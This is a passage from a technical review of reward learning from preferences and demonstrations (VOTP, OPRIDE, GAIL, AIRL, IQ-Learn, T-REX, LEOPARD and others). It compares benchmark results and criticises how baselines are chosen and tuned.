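If the discounted log-probabilities of the recorded actions add up to −20 for segment A and −30 for segment B, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is 0.731. Training makes the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones, without a reward model or Q-function. But this loss uses only labelled segments, so learning from the rest of the recordings requires an added cloning step.

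DPPO (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) makes more use of the unlabelled recordings. It trains a network to predict which of two segments the teacher would prefer, and uses that network to label more pairs. It then trains the policy to act more like the preferred segments than the rejected ones.

APPO (Kang and Oh, 2025) treats training as a game between the policy and a model of the task. The model must fit the data while giving the policy the lowest score it can, which makes the policy less likely to rely on doubtful rewards. Flow-to-Better (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, to turn a poorer trajectory into a better one. The policy then imitates the improved trajectories.

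### Ten labels can be worse than none

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* contains the broadest recent comparison of these methods and introduces VOTP. A network trained on videos of everyday human activity turns each clip into a vector. VOTP matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones to minimize the total distance between matched vectors, then uses the matches to infer preferences between unlabelled clips. It considers 10,000 unlabelled pairs for a walking robot or 50,000 for a robot arm and keeps the clearest of these inferred preferences, called pseudo-labels. The rest of the pipeline is the same as in P-IQL, the plain baseline, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the pseudo-labels.

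Every preference-based method used ten labels per task and five seeds. The tasks were four locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings, and four robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Locomotion scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, and robot-arm scores are success rates in per cent. The averages below are computed from the per-task scores, and for SURF and LiRE they differ by up to two points from the paper's printed averages.

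| Method | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| IQL with the true reward | 93.6 | 71.0 |
| VOTP | 92.8 | 67.6 |
| LiRE | 84.9 | 64.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 52.1 | 51.9 |
| APPO | 21.5 | 51.6 |
| IQL with zero reward | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| SURF | 60.7 | 49.0 |
| Flow-to-Better | 85.4 | 48.6 |
| IPL | 46.4 | 42.4 |
| CPL | 26.8 | 42.4 |
| DPPO | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| P-IQL (plain baseline) | 65.3 | 31.0 |

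On locomotion, P-IQL does better than five of the eight more elaborate methods. On the robot arm, all eight beat it, but so do cloning and zero reward, by about 20 points. IQL therefore did worse there with a reward learned from ten labels than with no reward. Even the true reward with its sign reversed averaged 34.2%, slightly more than P-IQL's 31.0%.

IQL's settings may explain part of this. The robot-arm runs used $\beta=10$, so a difference of 1 in estimated value makes one action count about 22,000 times as much as another. A wrong reward can therefore leave most of the good actions in the recordings with almost no influence on the policy.

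Only LiRE and VOTP clearly beat cloning on the robot arm, and only they beat P-IQL on all eight datasets. The other methods gain 9 to 21 points over P-IQL on the robot arm, but cloning gains as much without using the labels, so these gains don't show that the methods make good use of ten labels. LiRE's result is surprising because ten labels produce so few extra pairs, and the comparison doesn't explain it.

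The low scores of CPL and APPO do not show that these methods are poor in general. Earlier Meta-World experiments, including those with CPL, used up to 10,000 labels. In nearly all of the tasks here, the simulated teacher based its preferences on total true reward, whereas CPL assumes that preferences are based on regret. Most of the other methods had some tuning, but Flow-to-Better ran with its default settings because one run took about two days.

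On a real robot arm, the plain baseline, P-IQL, did better than cloning. People had recorded the arm while controlling it remotely, and half of their attempts had failed. With 5 labels for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer, P-IQL succeeded in 50% of trials on both tasks. Cloning succeeded in 20% and 40%, and VOTP in 80% and 70%. Copying the recordings is a weak strategy when half of them show failures, so even a rough reward can help. But each figure comes from ten trials, so P-IQL beat cloning on the drawer by only one trial.

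### Which recorded pairs should the teacher compare?

OPRL also selects the pairs that the teacher sees. In Maze2D-Umaze, the small maze, Shin and colleagues started with five random pairs and added one per round, chosen by disagreement among seven reward models. After five rounds, this method scored 93.5, compared with 78.2 for random pairs, on a scale where the true reward gives 100 and a random policy gives 0. The 15 labels that were enough in this maze came from the five initial pairs and ten rounds of selection.

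The 15.3-point lead is somewhat uncertain. It is an average over three seeds, and it shrinks to 6.7 points (96.2 against 89.5) under the interquartile mean, which gives extreme runs less weight. After the same five rounds, the two sets of reward models predicted labels for new pairs about equally well, with 81.7% correct under disagreement selection and 81.8% under random selection. So the better score may not have come from a more accurate reward.

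The result also depends on the task and the policy learner. Shin and colleagues used AWR (advantage-weighted regression), which weights recorded actions much as IQL does. When they switched to CQL, another offline algorithm, random pairs scored 87.0 in the same maze and pairs chosen by disagreement scored 54.8. In Flow-Merge, a simulation of traffic joining a motorway, random pairs scored higher even with AWR, at 110.1 to 89.0. They also had six people each label 100 random pairs from a larger maze, and the program then chose 15 from each person's set. Random choice averaged 119.8 and disagreement 117.3, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. A pool of 100 pairs may have been too small to make selection worthwhile.

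Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that disagreement about the reward is the wrong thing to look for. Two reward models may disagree widely about what a robot should do after it has fallen over, but a good policy will rarely get there. OPRIDE therefore trains a value function on each reward model and asks about the two trajectories that maximise

$$\left|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\right|$$

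Suppose one value function scores the trajectories at 10 and 4 and another scores them at 5 and 9. The expression equals 10, and the answer would help decide between the two functions. If the second function's scores are instead 5 and −1, the expression is 0, because both functions score the first trajectory 6 points higher. OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor at the steps where the value estimates vary most, so that uncertain future rewards count for less.

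An ablation on seven Meta-World tasks kept the lower discount factor and changed only how the questions were chosen. With ten labels per task, random questions averaged 58.1, questions chosen by disagreement 56.8, and questions chosen by OPRIDE's rule 83.5. This supports the argument against disagreement, although nearly two thirds of OPRIDE's lead over random questions came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping.

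Yang, Hu and colleagues used IQL for every method in their main comparison. OPRIDE averaged 61.3 over 24 Meta-World tasks with ten labels each, compared with 35.6 for Preference Transformer and 32.9 for OPRL. IDRL, a 2021 method that also searches for questions that distinguish good policies from one another, averaged 52.5, so it already provided much of OPRIDE's improvement over OPRL.

Yang, Hu and colleagues also ran IQL with zero reward on seven of the tasks, where it averaged 36.7. On the same seven, OPRL averaged 12.2 and Preference Transformer 26.9, so two standard baselines again did worse than zero reward. OPRIDE averaged 60.2, but on the task of pushing an object to a target it scored 59.1, only slightly above the 57.5 for zero reward. The zero-reward scores may be unreliable, because IQL with zero reward should score close to cloning, which scores 1.2 on the pushing task elsewhere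 in the paper.

### When the recordings limit every method

With larger label budgets, the policy learner can matter more than the labels. Yang, Hsu and colleagues gave 2,000 labels per task to FB-PbRL, their method, which learns a general description of the environment before it uses any labels. The recordings came from simulated bodies exploring without a task, with five million steps per body. The table gives average returns, out of 1,000, over four tasks per body. The column "FB with reward model" shows a variant that has the same pre-training but uses an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model.

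| Body | DPPO | LiRE | OPRL | FB with reward model | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 313 | 276 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 233 | 254 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 379 | 631 | 714 | 847 |
| Point mass | 16 | 102 | 338 | not reported | 571 |

On the walker, five established methods (the three in the table plus OPPO and CLARIFY) all scored between 233 and 254. They use labels in very different ways, so poor rewards seem unlikely to explain why all five scored about the same. Perhaps their policy learners could learn little from exploratory recordings with any reward. Running IQL on the true reward would have tested this, but the main comparison includes neither that run nor P-IQL.

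The variant with an ordinary reward model scored 601 on the walker, more than twice the score of any of the five. So most of FB-PbRL's lead there comes from its pre-training and the accompanying policy learning. Its different way of using the labels accounts for the rest, the increase from 601 to 763.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues also used stored labels from people, and their results showed that LiRE needs a teacher who can label comparisons on request. On two datasets of a simulated hand turning a pen, LiRE scored 4.5 and 14.4, FB-PbRL 70.2 and 89.0, and DPPO 76.3 and 75.1. The researchers attribute LiRE's failure to its need for segments that appear in several comparisons. On a button-pressing dataset that LiRE's developers had collected, LiRE reached 70.0% and FB-PbRL 71.2%.

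### How many labels the plain baseline needs

Recent papers use different baselines. VOTP, OPRIDE and FB-PbRL are all compared with LiRE, while IPL, CPL, DPPO and OPRL each appear in two of the three comparisons. Only the VOTP paper lists P-IQL by name, though OPRL followed by IQL is similar. Scores from different papers also cannot be compared directly. On Meta-World, VOTP reports success rates and OPRIDE reports normalised returns, and the two papers use different recorded trajectories.

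The number of labels can change the conclusion as much as the choice of baselines. OPRIDE's score on the hammer task rose from 50.3 with 10 labels to 75.9 with 20 and 79.1 with 30, then changed little between 30 and 100 labels. FB-PbRL's return on the quadruped fell by only about 10% when the number of labels was cut from 2,000 to 200.

The VOTP paper reports results for P-IQL, the plain baseline, with 5 to 1,000 labels. P-IQL matched training on the true reward with roughly 50 to 100 labels on the D4RL locomotion tasks and about 1,000 on Meta-World. VOTP needed fewer labels in every case except one walking dataset. Earlier papers typically used up to 500 labels on D4RL and up to 10,000 on Meta-World, several times what P-IQL needed here. With that many labels, a new method has little room to beat P-IQL on these tasks.

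## Which baselines are used when there are only a few demonstrations?

On the simulated robot arm, behavioural cloning used no preference labels but did better than most methods that had ten. Comparisons between methods that learn from demonstrations also use cloning as the first baseline, and it is sometimes hard to outperform there too.

### Behavioural cloning

Cloning treats the demonstrations as a supervised-learning problem. Each recorded state is an input and the action taken there is the correct answer. For $N$ recorded pairs, training minimises

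$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

which makes the recorded actions likely under the policy. With continuous actions and a fixed amount of noise, this amounts to minimising the squared error between predicted and recorded actions.

The loss scores each step separately, which causes trouble on long tasks. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) explains that a small mistake takes the agent to a state slightly unlike those in the recordings, where another mistake is more likely, and that recovery gets harder as the errors compound. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance per step of leaving the states it knows how to handle, and never returns to them. On average, it spends 10.9 steps off course in a 50-step task and 37.2 in a 100-step task, more than three times as many. If it could recover right after each mistake, the averages would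 be only 0.5 and 1.

Errors have less time to build up in short tasks such as Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) compared cloning with its own method, GAIL, on this task. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11.0, close to the expert's −4.1. GAIL scored −67.2, which was worse than the −43.2 scored by random actions.

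Cloning learns no reward, but it belongs in every comparison because it shows how well a policy can do from the demonstrations alone. It also needs no practice, whereas GAIL needed 25 million steps of it on most of the simulated walking robots in the same paper. If a method that learns a reward does no better than cloning, its practice was wasted unless the reward has some later use.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches in a way that helps predict which will do better. Cloning can reproduce the expert only if the network can represent the expert's policy. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a reward whose best policy behaves like the expert. The reward is sometimes much simpler than the policy. For example, "be close to the cup" is a short description of a task that requires complicated motor commands, and a few demonstrations might be enough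 to identify that reward.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, avoids the problem that a zero reward fits any demonstrations. It makes the stronger assumption that the demonstrator picks each trajectory $\tau$ with a probability that grows exponentially with its return.

$$P_\theta(\tau) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R_\theta(\tau')}}$$

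This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to every possible trajectory instead of two. If a task allows only three trajectories and the current reward model gives them returns of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A reward of zero everywhere would give each trajectory a probability of one third, so it is a worse explanation of a demonstrator who always picks the first.

Training raises the log-probability of the demonstrations by following the gradient

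$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{demos}}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

The first term increases the reward of what the expert did, and the second decreases the reward of what an agent would do under the current reward model. In the example, the return of the demonstrated trajectory goes up in proportion to 0.335, and the returns of the other two go down in proportion to 0.245 and 0.090. Learning stops when the agent's behaviour gives the same average as the expert's.

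The simple formula assumes that actions have predictable results. For environments with chance in them, Ho and Ermon use a causal version, which can be written as a search for the reward $r$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[R] - \max_{\pi}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] + H(\pi)\right)$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's choices, so the inner search looks for a policy that earns a high return while acting as randomly as possible. This search takes most of the computation because the program must solve a reinforcement-learning problem again each time the reward changes.

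Deep inverse reinforcement learning (Deep IRL) computes reward with a neural network, where early versions of inverse reinforcement learning used a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. When the possible trajectories can't all be listed, the program estimates the second term of the loss from the agent's recent runs. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) points out that this loss has no lower bound. The network can keep widening the gap in reward between the expert's runs and the agent's, so researchers can't wait for the loss to settle and have to fix the number of training passes in advance.

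The number of passes per round greatly affects the final return. Brown, Ek and Mullins tried one, two, four and eight passes on Ant, a four-legged robot, with 16 seeds each, and got final returns of −295, 1,320, 1,780 and 1,340. A paper that ran Deep IRL with a single pass could therefore report a large improvement just because the baseline was poorly tuned.

### Reading a reward from a discriminator

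GAIL avoids the inner search by training two networks in turns. A discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the agent. (Ho and Ermon's own formulas use the opposite convention.) It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\ln D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1-D(s,a))]$$

The agent receives a high reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. After the agent improves a little, the discriminator trains again on the new behaviour. Because the agent learns from whole runs in the environment, it learns the consequences of its own mistakes. Ho and Ermon prove that the ideal outcome is a policy that visits each state-action pair as often as the expert does.

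There are several ways to turn $D$ into a reward. The third formula in the table comes from AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D), GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D), AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

Once a GAIL agent matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the reward is constant. GAIL can therefore produce an excellent policy but a reward that would be useless for training another one. It is a fair baseline for task performance, but not for the quality of a learned reward.

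AIRL tries to recover a reward that outlasts the training. It builds the discriminator from a learned function $f$ and the current policy:

$$D = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Substituting this into the third row of the table gives a reward of $f - \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. The two $h$ terms can absorb the effect of moving to a better or worse state. Summed over a run, they cancel except at the two ends, so they do not change which policy is best. The remaining term, $g$, should describe the goal itself. In the original design, $g$ depends only on the state when the aim is to reuse the reward. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), AIRL's advantage over GAIL is that its reward carries over better when the environment's dynamics change.

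Demonstrations in a single environment may leave the reward ambiguous. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results showing that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity, and studies how to choose the dynamics so that few demonstrations are needed. If changing the environment is easy, recording the expert once on a heavy robot and once on a light one may be more informative than recording twice on the same robot. A comparison that counts only demonstrations would not show this difference.

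*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest experiment on these methods, with more than 500,000 agents trained on ten tasks and over 50 design choices varied. AIRL's reward formula did best when the demonstrations came from trained policies. Its special discriminator did not help. The $h$ terms made little difference, and the policy term hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with the off-policy algorithm SAC. The researchers note that both parts were meant for transfer, which they did not test. "AIRL" in a results table may refer only to the reward formula, so it is worth checking which parts were used.

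### How the sign of the reward can mislead

The first two formulas in the table give rewards with a fixed sign, which matters in tasks that end early when the agent fails. GAIL's reward is always positive, so every extra step adds to the return. A simulated walker that stands still for 1,000 steps, with $D$ at 0.1, gets a total reward of 105. One that walks like the expert for 40 steps, with $D$ at 0.9, and then falls gets 92, so the agent learns to stay upright before it learns to walk, whatever the demonstrations show.

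The reward $\ln D$ has the opposite error, because it is negative at every step. Walking fairly well, at $D=0.9$, adds up to −105 over 1,000 steps, while falling over after five bad steps adds up to only −11.5, so the agent has a reason to end the run immediately. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training most of its rewards will also be negative because the discriminator easily identifies the agent.

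In half of Orsini and colleagues' tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones went with better behaviour. On these tasks, the positive reward did much better than the others without a correction for its sign. The researchers then added absorbing states, a fix from an earlier method called DAC. When an episode ends, the program continues it in a special state that marks the end, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state as for any other. The agent then gains nothing by ending an episode early or late unless the expert did so too. This correction removed the positive reward's advantage, so much of its earlier success had come from its sign and not from imitation.

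A run with a constant positive reward would reveal the same problem. Brown, Ek and Mullins avoided it by giving every episode a fixed length.

### IQ-Learn

The alternation between agent and discriminator is often unstable. IQ-Learn, which Divyansh Garg and colleagues published in 2021, keeps the maximum-entropy objective but needs only one network. It takes its reward from a Q-function in the same way as IPL, and calculates the value of a state as

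$$V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

The Q-function also determines the policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. If there are two actions with values of 2 and 0, the policy picks the first one 88% of the time. The reward and policy therefore stay consistent, and training is a single maximisation over $Q$ instead of an adversarial game between the two. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still uses IQ-Learn as its representative method for learning from demonstrations.

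The reward that IQ-Learn recovers depends on the value of the next state, and therefore on the dynamics of the environment in which the expert was recorded. IQ-Learn is a strong baseline for the policy, but a researcher who wants to reuse the reward in a different environment has less reason to rely on it than on AIRL.

### From demonstrations to preference pairs

All the methods so far treat the demonstrations as good behaviour to match, so they give an agent little incentive to do better. T-REX, by Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues (2019), starts from ranked demonstrations of differing quality. It cuts short pieces from two demonstrations, labels the piece from the higher-ranked one as preferred, and trains a reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model learns what distinguishes the better demonstrations from the poor ones. If the higher-ranked demonstrations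 showed faster running, an agent can get a higher reward by running faster than any of the demonstrators.

Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 training pairs, and cutting pieces from them gives thousands, but the ranking contains less feedback than the number of pairs suggests. A full ranking of twelve items conveys at most 29 bits, because there are about 479 million possible orders. Some of the pieces' labels will also be wrong, as with SURF's shortened segments.

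D-REX, from the same group and year, does not need people to rank the demonstrations. It trains a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning, then runs that policy with more and more random actions mixed in. It ranks the runs from least to most noise, on the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour, and learns a reward from this ranking as T-REX does.

D-REX ranks trajectories by how much noise was added to a cloned policy, so it only works if the clone performs well enough for noise to make it worse. In Ho and Ermon's tests on Hopper, a one-legged robot, cloning from four demonstrations scored 51, against 14 for random actions and 3,571 for the expert. Adding noise to such a policy would only rank failures against other failures. With very few demonstrations, D-REX has the same weakness as cloning, so a comparison should report the clone's score alongside D-REX's.

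Both methods turn demonstrations into preference pairs. The reward model and its loss are the same as for pairs labelled by a teacher, so researchers can change the source of the pairs while holding everything else fixed. Brown, Ek and Mullins argue that pairs drawn only from the demonstrations leave out the fact that the demonstrations are better than most other behaviour, including the agent's current behaviour.

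Their own method, LEOPARD, adds those comparisons. It treats each good demonstration as the winner against the agent's runs and against any lower-ranked demonstration:

$$P = \frac{e^{R(\text{demo})}}{e^{R(\text{demo})}+\sum_{\text{worse}} e^{R(\tau)}}$$

Unlike the Deep IRL loss, the negative logarithm of this probability can't fall below zero, so training can continue until the loss levels off. LEOPARD accepts preference labels too, but Brown, Ek and Mullins also tested it with demonstrations alone. It averaged 5,020 on HalfCheetah, against 1,790 for the best setting of Deep IRL, and 3,000 against 1,780 on Ant. On Cliff Walking, a small grid task, Deep IRL averaged 849 and LEOPARD 580, a difference within the noise. Those two averages exclude 3 of LEOPARD's 16 runs as outliers and none of Deep IRL's, so the real gap may be wider.

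LEOPARD beats Deep IRL by a large margin on the two robots, but it used a ranking of the demonstrations that Deep IRL could not use, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from the ranking. The comparison also lacks a cloned policy, so it doesn't show whether either method was worth its practice time on these tasks.

### The older experiments on how many are enough

Most claims about demonstration efficiency go back to Ho and Ermon's 2016 experiments, in which the experts were policies trained on the true reward. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but newer papers still copy the set-up.

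| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Walker | 11 | 5,947 | 6,850 | 6,717 |
| Walker | 25 | 1,599 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
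| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

GAIL needs far fewer demonstrations than cloning on all five robots. The size of the gap is less certain, partly because each demonstration consisted of only about 50 state-action pairs. Four demonstrations therefore gave cloning about 200 examples, while four complete recordings of 1,000 steps would have given it 4,000. Orsini and colleagues, who also kept only every 20th pair, say that this is done to make the tasks harder. It probably hurts cloning most, since cloning has no other data.

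Second, cloning on Walker got much worse when the number of demonstrations rose from 11 to 25, although more data should not hurt it. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven trained policies on the simpler tasks, but the figures for the walking robots appear to come from one policy each, so a single unlucky run could explain the drop.

Feature expectation matching, an older and simpler method that restricts the reward to a weighted sum of fixed features, also did as well as the expert on the Hopper robot. It scored 3,572 with four demonstrations, so GAIL's flexible discriminator was unnecessary there. The discriminator was essential on the Ant robot, where feature expectation matching did worse than random actions.

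Orsini and colleagues used 11 demonstrations throughout, so their study can't show how the ranking of methods changes with that number. They also tested Ho and Ermon's prediction that starting GAIL from a cloned policy would speed up learning considerably, but the gain was very small on most tasks. The cloned policy got worse almost immediately because it was trained using a discriminator and value estimates that were still random.

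When an agent learns from camera images, a few demonstrations are less effective on some tasks. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) tested its method, VMAIL, with ten, five and one demonstrations. On a cheetah-running task, VMAIL lost little performance even with one. On a walker task, five were still nearly enough, but with one VMAIL struggled to reach the expert's level. The numbers are much larger in BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that behavioral cloning needed between 125,000 and 354,000 demonstrations there to succeed more than 99% of the time. The paper's smallest test set had 64 times fewer, which is still about 2,000 for the easiest task.

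Nearly all of these demonstrations came from machines, and Orsini and colleagues found that results with them do not reliably hold for human demonstrations. They had human recordings for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. GAIL's reward formula did better than AIRL's with the human recordings but worse with machine demonstrations. Smaller discriminators and stronger safeguards against overfitting helped more with the human recordings. Hiding the expert's actions from the discriminator also helped with them, although it usually hurt performance with machine demonstrations.

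A likely reason is that people pause, vary their speed and stop when they think the job is done. The agent had exactly 200 steps per episode, so it could not fully match the human recordings that were longer. AIRL's formula corresponds to a measure of mismatch that can grow without limit, whereas GAIL's has a maximum, so GAIL may tolerate unavoidable mismatch. Two tasks are weak evidence for this explanation, but they do show that a ranking based on machine demonstrations can reverse with human ones.

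Robomimic, a benchmark by Ajay Mandlekar, Danfei Xu and colleagues (2021), tests the same question on robot arms with more human data. It has 200 demonstrations per task from one skilled operator, 300 from six people of mixed skill, and machine recordings for two of the tasks. On the human recordings, cloning with a network that keeps information from earlier steps generally worked best. On the machine recordings, BCQ, an offline reinforcement-learning method that also receives the true reward, did better. The machine data came from partly trained policies and included many failures, so the difference in results reflects the quality of the data as well as whether people or machines produced it. Cutting the human data to a fifth barely affected performance on the easiest task but greatly reduced it on the harder ones. *Value from Observations* (2025) still treats robomimic as an established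 benchmark, more realistic than D4RL.

### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often start from a single demonstration but also give the learner other data. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) uses one expert episode with the actions removed, plus a large set of unlabelled recordings. Those recordings include 200 expert trajectories in one setting and 30 in another, and in a third the researchers add none. All three settings nominally use one demonstration, but in the first the learner has 201 expert trajectories and only has to identify the 200 that are unlabelled.

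When the expert demonstrations record states but not actions, the baselines are SMODICE, PW-DICE and DILO. SMODICE is a selective form of cloning that finds recorded steps resembling the expert's states and copies the actions taken there. The expert can't be cloned directly without its actions, but the whole unlabelled set can be, and a method should at least outperform that.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also use one expert episode without actions, but their agent can practise. They argue that SMODICE and similar methods need the other recordings to cover every state the expert visits, which random behaviour seldom does. Their method, LWAIL, learns from a small set of random runs how hard it is to get from one state to another. For example, a robot may have to travel far between two positions that are close on a map if a wall separates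 them. The discriminator judges similarity by this learned distance, and they report expert-level results from a single expert episode.

LWAIL maps its reward to the range from 0 to 1, so the reward is never negative. On robots whose episodes end with a fall, some of the score could come from the reward's sign alone. Training with a constant reward of 0.5 would show how much.

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports scores above the expert's on Atari games and simulated robots, using fewer demonstrations than earlier work. Its agent earns extra reward for visiting uncertain or unfamiliar states. Curiosity bonuses alone can produce high scores in some video games, because the agent must survive to see anything new. The natural control is therefore an agent with the same bonuses and no demonstrations.

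In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) study tasks that vary from one attempt to the next, such as picking up mugs of different shapes. A few demonstrations can't cover every mug, so their method, MPG, also learns from plentiful demonstrations of related tasks. Its discriminator takes a demonstration, a state and an action, and predicts whether they belong to the same task. A second network estimates how many steps the agent is from any state the expert visited, and the agent is rewarded for getting closer. This helps far from the demonstrations, where an ordinary discriminator is least useful because it gives everything the same low score.

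MPG succeeded in 81.2% of attempts on average across maze, block-stacking and robot-arm tasks. Liu and Zhang compared it with nine baselines and picked the best one for each task, which gave an average of 56.5%. This is a demanding comparison, since no single baseline did that well. But the few-shot budget does not include the demonstrations of related tasks, which also took people time to provide.

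These papers do not agree on a successor to GAIL. The appropriate baseline depends on whether the demonstrations include actions, whether the agent can practise, and what other data it has. When the actions are known and the agent can practise, the usual baselines are still behavioural cloning and some form of adversarial imitation.

### What a shared library equalises

Different implementations of the same baseline can give different scores. In 2022 Adam Gleave, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues released *imitation*, an open-source Python library with tested versions of methods including behavioural cloning, GAIL, AIRL, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the preference-based method of Christiano and colleagues. The methods can all use the same environments, recordings and evaluation code, and those that use reinforcement learning can share the same algorithm. If AIRL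 beats GAIL when both use the same implementation of PPO, for example, the difference can't be due to a better version of PPO. The 2022 release did not include IQ-Learn, so comparing it with these methods still required code from a second source.

Running methods on shared code doesn't ensure that each one has suitable settings. Orsini and colleagues found that rescaling the inputs often had a much larger effect than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm, and that the same rescaling could help on one task and hurt on another. Without an explicit safeguard against overfitting, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Developers can use small diagnostic tasks such as those in DERAIL to find coding errors, but not to detect that a default learning rate is wrong for Humanoid.

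Researchers who use a library must also decide how much practice each method gets and whether to thin the recordings first. Even careful tuning is a problem when demonstrations are the only feedback. Orsini and colleagues report roughly what a user could expect after trying 13 random configurations and keeping the one with the highest true reward. Someone who has 11 recordings and no true reward could not choose a configuration this way.

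## What should a method that uses both kinds of feedback be compared with?

Many researchers collect both demonstrations and preference labels because each has a different weakness. An untrained agent may not do anything worth comparing, and a few demonstrations don't show which parts of the behavior mattered. A good score for a method that uses both can still be misleading, because one kind of feedback may account for the whole result, or because the method had more feedback in total than the methods it was compared with.

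### Demonstrations first, then preferences

The usual method trains the agent on demonstrations first, then refines its behaviour with preference labels. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues applied it to nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent learned to imitate the recordings, then played, and a teacher compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of its play. A reward model learned from these comparisons, and the agent then trained on the recordings again, this time with the model's predicted rewards. Finally, the agent practised for 50 million steps while the teacher kept comparing new clips. In most runs the teacher was a program that used the game's score.

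The recordings stay in the agent's replay buffer until the end of training, and an extra term in its loss pushes the estimated value of the tester's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. The basic version doesn't train the reward model on the recordings. Ibarz and colleagues also tried adding labels automatically, by pairing each clip of early play with a clip from the recordings and marking the recorded one as better. This adds 1,000 automatic labels to the teacher's first 500.

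They compared these agents with agents trained by imitation alone and on preferences alone, using budgets of 1,133 to 6,800 labels and running each set-up three times. According to the paper's results section, the agent trained on both kinds of feedback beat imitation on every game except Private Eye, which is eight of the nine games, but the figure in the abstract is seven. On six games, it beat imitation even with the smallest label budget.

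Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent is unlikely to find rewards by chance. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent trained on preferences alone made no progress. On Q\*bert, the agent did better with demonstrations and 1,133 preference labels than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Using just a fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly.

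On Enduro, a driving game, an agent trained on preferences alone reached about 1,600 points, but adding demonstrations and automatic labels lowered its score to 1,200. The tester averaged only 641, and the margin term probably kept pulling the agent towards the tester's weaker driving. When Ibarz and colleagues phased that term out during training, scores rose on Enduro but fell on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depended on the recordings. Automatic labels caused a similar problem on Breakout, where they favoured mediocre play because the tester never used the trick of sending the ball behind the wall.

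These experiments added one kind of feedback to the other, so the agent with both always had more feedback in total. To allow for this, Ibarz and colleagues also plotted scores against human time, and found that demonstrations typically halved the time needed to reach a given score. But the combined agent practised for 50 million steps, while the agent trained only by imitation didn't practise at all, so practice may account for part of the gain over imitation. They could have measured how much by training an agent that practised with the automatic labels but had no teacher.

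### Demonstrations as a starting belief

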